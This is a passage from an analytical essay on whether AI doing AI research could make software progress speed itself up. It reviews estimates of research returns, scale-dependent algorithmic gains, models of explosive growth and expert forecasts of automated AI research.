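Eth and Davidson think estimates like these leave out a lot of progress. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and make finished models run faster. These gains multiply the gains in training efficiency, and Eth and Davidson suggest that counting them could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, such as holding a useful conversation, could plausibly double it again.

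They also compare AI with computing in general. The typical family of algorithms has improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of 4. For computer hardware, they cite estimates of 5 to 7. (Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips, with λ at 1, also gives 5.) From all these estimates, they guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

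Eth and Davidson then cut this range to between 0.5 and 2, because past software researchers had growing computing power for experiments, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not.

The direction of each adjustment is reasonable, but its size is a guess. Counting more kinds of output also means counting the people who produced them, and the number of people who fine-tune models and build tools for them has probably grown very quickly. That would offset some of the increase in r. Little is known about the true value of r, and the final range reflects this by including both values at which progress would accelerate and values at which it would fade.

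### Missing researchers and scarce chips

Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind all these estimates are badly flawed. Many ideas come from outside the group whose effort is counted. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, uses residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work on computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out researchers at universities and other companies.

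This error probably makes the estimate of r too low. Staff and computing power have most likely grown more slowly at universities than at OpenAI, so a broader measure of effort would grow more slowly. If total effort had only doubled each year, r in the OpenAI example would be 1.6 instead of 0.96.

The measures of output are weak as well. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. They suspect, however, that progress sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They also doubt that the formula still holds when research effort grows by several orders of magnitude in a few years.

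Their most important correction is for computing power. When AI takes over research on a fixed stock of chips, labour multiplies but the computing available for experiments may not. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, only a third of r counts towards the threshold, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

Dividing r by three is right only if better software doesn't increase the number of experiments researchers can run. If that number grows in proportion to A^u, as in the earlier discussion of equipment, the share of r that counts is ⅓ + ⅔u. The table shows three estimates of r multiplied by this share. Progress accelerates only if the result is above 1.

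| Estimate | r | If experiments get no cheaper (u = 0) | If they benefit half as much as labour (u = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### Three times a year or sixty

Estimates of how fast AI software improves have diverged since 2024, and the estimated value of r changes with them. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose figures imply that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls to about a third of its previous level each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a fourfold improvement a year, and a calculation from prices gave a threefold rate.

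Other methods give much higher numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold a year and, from Epoch AI, tenfold a year, both of which cover improvements at every stage of development as well as initial training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least training compute any model has used to reach a given level of ability falls about 60-fold a year. Part of that fall may reflect copying, because developers who are catching up can learn from what the leaders have done and even train on the leaders' outputs.

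The table converts these rates into r, on the assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 4-fold | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 3.7 |

The growth of research effort is less uncertain than the gain in efficiency. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If research effort grew fourfold instead of threefold, r would fall to 0.8 in the first row and 1.7 in the tenfold row. These changes are smaller than the difference in r between a threefold and a tenfold gain in efficiency.

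### Gains that need larger computers

All of these rates are calculated as if each improvement were a fixed multiplier, so that a technique that halves the compute needed to train a small model also halves it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

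Researchers trained small language models with and without techniques that developers adopted in the past decade. Most of the techniques reduced the computing needed by less than half. Their effects also overlapped: multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the techniques together gave 7.9-fold. This is a reason for caution about Eth and Davidson's assumption that different kinds of improvement multiply, although their examples involve more distinct stages of development.

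The gain from the Transformer grew substantially with scale. In these experiments, a Transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as an LSTM to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of models in 2017 and several hundred-fold at that of models in 2023. A later correction to how developers divide computing between bigger models and more training text also matters more at large scale.

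For the largest models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. These two changes account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with about a millionth as much computing, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. If research effort triples every year, these rates give an r of 0.7 for the largest models and 0.25 for the small ones.

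The figures for large models are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the measured trends would change them substantially. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found negligible scale-dependent gains using data on published models. But newer models in such data are usually larger too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better methods from those of more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled experiments are better evidence that scale-dependent gains exist, but the size of these gains in frontier models remains uncertain.

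Scale dependence makes any estimate of r less reliable because efficiency can appear to improve without any new ideas. If a company trains ever larger models with the same modern design, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63 percent a year in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, because the design's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Relative to a standard Transformer, the advantage stays at twofold. If research effort tripled each year, r would be 0.4 when measured against the LSTM and zero when measured against the Transformer.

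The problem is worse if hardware stops growing. The usual model treats AI capability as algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by the computing used for training (T). As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that better algorithms help only if there is enough computing to use them, so capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T.

| | A | T | Capability in the usual model | Capability in the alternative |
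|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithms and computing both improve tenfold | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms improve another tenfold, computing stays fixed | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The two models make the same predictions while algorithms and computing grow together, as they have throughout the history of modern AI, but entirely different ones once computing stops growing. An r above 1 in past data would fit either model, so it can't show that AI researchers could keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips.

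However, researchers may have found improvements that work best at large scale because they expected to have larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for other kinds, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues' data also stop in 2023 and leave out reasoning models, which by one estimate they cite brought as much improvement as a tenfold increase in training computing.

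*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if progress depends on scale, better algorithms may improve capability much more for developers with more computing power, even if that computing power isn't growing. A leading company could therefore have more left to gain from better algorithms than experiments on small models suggest.

A larger research workforce would still have to recognise the best ideas, which small tests can miss. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that halves the computing needed in a small training run but cuts it by a factor of 1,000 in one ten billion times larger.

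### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical analysis of the existing data would add little, and that experiments would now be more informative. Besides randomly assigning computing budgets, they propose measuring how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers can change the data while keeping the algorithm fixed in an experiment, but not in a survey of published models. If better data account for most of the progress, they would think it less likely for software progress to accelerate itself.

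They also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have begun testing this for older techniques. The same test on recent improvements would show how much AI researchers could achieve with small experiments, though its final stage would need as much computing power as a leading company's largest training run.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper method, asking research managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would only be opinions, but they would come from people who decide how to divide real budgets between researchers and computing power.

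## What the returns imply for forecasts of faster research

Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, and the difference would matter greatly if AI did all the research itself on a fixed stock of chips. The growth rate of software efficiency, A, would then be proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose software efficiency at first grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, and λ is 0.75. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.5. The first doubling takes 7 months, and each later one takes 16 percent less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take 3.6 years in total. If β is 1, then r is 0.75. The first doubling takes about 8 months, and each later one takes 19 percent longer than the one before.

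With A starting at 1 and growing at an initial rate g₀ (here ln 3, or about 1.1), the exact path is

A = [1 − (λ−β)·g₀·t]^(−1/(λ−β))

where t is time in years. When λ equals β, A simply triples every year.

| Years | Efficiency if r = 0.75 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 9 | 24 |
| 3 | 11 | 27 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | no finite value |
| 10 | 197 | 59,049 | no finite value |

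The cases would be hard to tell apart after one year with today's measurements, but after three years they differ by a factor of almost a hundred. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so something outside the formula, such as the time a training run takes, would have to end the acceleration in the last column.

An r below 1 still allows a burst of very fast progress. Suppose AI takes over research all at once and multiplies research effort tenfold. With a λ of 0.75, the growth rate of software efficiency jumps by a factor of 5.6. If r is 0.75, growth then slows but takes three years to return to its old rate. By that time software is 1,000 times as efficient, compared with 27 times if the old rate had continued.

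### Three links in the loop

People still do much of the research, so effort doesn't yet rise in proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into steps that someone could measure. More efficient software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Let c be the elasticity of capability to software efficiency, and x the elasticity of research effort to capability. Research effort then grows in proportion to A^(x·c), the growth rate of A varies as A^(λ·x·c − β), and progress speeds up if

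r · x · c > 1

When r·x·c exceeds 1, Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would speed up even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. In the simplest case x·c is 1, so the condition is that r exceeds 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They define capability as the exponential of the score, so x is roughly the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. They use their rough estimate of 1 for r. They set c to 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. This value of c comes from the relation between models' scores and the computing used to train them. It assumes that better algorithms are as good as more computing, which may be false if the best algorithms need larger computers.

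There is almost no direct evidence on x, but the condition 1 · x · 6.5 > 1 holds only if x is at least about 0.15, meaning that each additional point adds about 15 percent to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

The actual response seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point ((ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087). Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

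At 9 percent, the three factors multiply to 0.56. Feedback of this strength can't sustain an acceleration, but in the standard formula it multiplies the long-run effect of any outside increase in research effort by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Hiring people and buying chips would therefore raise the level of technology more than twice as much as they would without the feedback.

### Why 9 percent may be too high or out of date

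The fourfold figure is the staff's own impression. METR (2026) notes that it is very difficult to design an experiment that measures such gains accurately. An influential experiment in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. In a later survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Even the upper figure, spread over 16 points, would be only 4 percent per point. (Anthropic's survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points don't match exactly.)

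Research effort also grows by less than researchers' productivity, because research needs computing power too. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by 59 percent. Over 16 points, that is about 3 percent per point, a fifth of what the threshold requires.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent response would be 17 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The use of agents has certainly risen. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than its researchers, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

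The threshold depends on r, so it is just as uncertain. The table shows the threshold recalculated for several estimates of how fast software improves, assuming that research effort triples every year and that c is 6.5.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 23 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 14 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

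If software improves tenfold a year, a response of 9 percent would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation can't rule out that one has begun, although the most likely corrections to the fourfold figure would all weaken the case for it.

An acceleration could also be short. Suppose a system depends on two processes that each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's share to almost nothing nearly doubles the system's efficiency, but almost all the remaining computing then goes to the process AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think spurts are most likely where people can check improvements easily. For the same reason, AI could become much better at optimising software without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy.

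### Feedback through other industries

The calculation so far covers only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds links between software and other fields of research. For instance, better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips let companies run more AI researchers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips raises the flow of new improvements by 0.7 percent in that field and 0.4 percent in the other. If only software improves, its flow of improvements rises by a smaller percentage than its level, so its percentage growth slows. If both improve by 1 percent, each flow rises by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 percent, and growth in both speeds up. Because of these links, the two fields together can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. With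 many fields, the test for acceleration is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of these elasticities is above 1.

There is also an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

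The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it can't be used to predict when the six years would start. It also assumes that returns observed at today's levels of effort would hold at vastly higher levels. Trammell's argument about a ceiling on parallel work is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

The economic loop has little support in current data on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The loop is easier to see inside the AI industry, where companies' revenue has tripled each year. But investors fund much of these companies' spending, so for now the money for more research depends partly on what investors expect AI to do.

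### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI systems doing research could bring a century's worth of progress in technology as a whole in less than ten years. This doesn't require an r above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which give an r of 0.31, and they assume ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues measured.

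Their forecast depends instead on an enormous increase in effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year, which in their formula sustains productivity growth of 1.25 percent. They estimate that the research capacity of AI grows at least 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times cheaper to run and companies add 2.5 times as much computing power for running them. (They call this 600 times faster than human growth, since 2,400 percent is 600 times 4 percent. The formula uses continuous growth rates, and by that measure AI's growth is about 80 times as fast.)

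In their conservative scenario, AI research effort matches humanity's total and then grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in all. They calculate that technology would improve about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual rate. Solving their equation in continuous time gives a smaller gain of 33-fold, or about 280 years of progress.

This result could be sensitive to λ, so the table repeats the conservative scenario with other values, adjusting β each time so that the formula still fits the past. The last row replaces the power S^λ with a logarithm, which means each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount to growth instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor.

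| Return to research effort | Technology after ten years | Years of progress at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 48 times as good | 310 |
| λ = 0.75 | 33 times | 280 |
| λ = 0.5 | 15 times | 220 |
| λ = 0.25 | 2.9 times | 86 |
| Logarithmic, with β = 2.4 | 1.6 times | 38 |

The forecast does not depend much on λ. A century of progress in a decade remains possible until λ falls below about 0.27, which is lower than most estimates. The logarithm makes much more difference, even though its elasticity at the start is also 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this case in a footnote, which credits Trammell with the point. Ignoring the rising difficulty of ideas, they find that ten million times the research effort would raise growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year. That is more than a tenfold rise, but growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. Average growth over the ten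 years is about seven times the usual rate, so the decade would bring only 70 years of progress, or 38 if ideas become harder to find.

The logarithm may be more accurate for so large an increase. Researchers would divide up the easiest tasks first, and the rest would be harder and harder to split. But 38 years of progress in ten years would still be faster than anything in modern history.

The fivefold growth in effort also depends on the returns to research, because the scenario relies on algorithms continuing to improve 2.5-fold a year. If AI research receives a constant share of the growing effort, this requires an r of about 0.57 for AI software (ln 2.5 divided by ln 5). Most estimates of r are higher, though some fall below 0.57 once they allow for scarce computing power.

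MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that thinking can't replace every experiment. They answer that fields such as mathematics and computational biology could advance so quickly that the average would still speed up tenfold, and that millions of AI researchers could learn far more from each experiment and reanalyse old data. The second argument is good. The first fits badly with their numbers, which are based on productivity across the whole economy. A century's worth of progress in mathematics would barely raise that productivity if factories, hospitals and building sites improved at their usual pace.

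### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. METR asked them how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. It measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median expert gave this acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

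These numbers do not show scepticism about AI, because the question asked about a very large acceleration. Neither group expected the growth of computing power to accelerate much, so most of the acceleration would have had to come from better algorithms. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency about threefold. To triple the combined rate through algorithms alone, efficiency would have to rise almost 550-fold a year. If r is below 1, that could happen only briefly, after a very large jump in research effort. A chance of 20 percent therefore implies considerable confidence in the returns to research.

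The forecasters also gave estimates for a scenario in which AI outperforms people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. Both groups apparently thought that even a huge supply of capable researchers would probably not triple the pace. There were 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians are only a rough guide to informed opinion.

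People can also agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about how much it will speed up research. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a bolder forecast in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He gives a 60 percent chance that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027. He argues that AI research is mostly engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system, fix what breaks and enlarge it again, and seldom need a radically new idea.

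He supports this with rapid gains on engineering tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. On a broader task, improving small language models after their initial training, models achieved about half as much as human teams.

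Clark's forecast is about who does the work rather than how fast it goes, since a model could train its successor unaided and take just as long as people would have. The forecast does depend on returns, because it assumes that improvements requiring no new ideas won't run out. The apple-picking model suggests that they might, at least between one generation of models and the next. Clark says that uncreative systems would improve themselves more slowly, and he doesn't expect full automation in 2027 because of the need for creativity. AI's mathematical results since May have weakened that reason for doubt, but AI has a poor record at inventing training methods.

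Clark also expects progress to speed up, and told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further". That would take much more than automation. The product of the three links would have to stay above 1, unless the supply of chips or people grew fast enough to make up the difference.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like Clark's forecast, this is a prediction about ability, but it is more modest because humans would supervise the system. The company could meet its target whatever the value of r. It warns that its overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent use, because researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that agents do worst and computing power may become scarcer.

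A rough calculation shows how large that gap could be. If each of the 3.1 days of agent work were as useful as a day of human work, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times as much research labour in August as its staff alone supplied. With a weight of one third on labour, a σ of 1 and a λ of 0.75, progress would be about 42 percent faster. The true gain was probably smaller, because agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.
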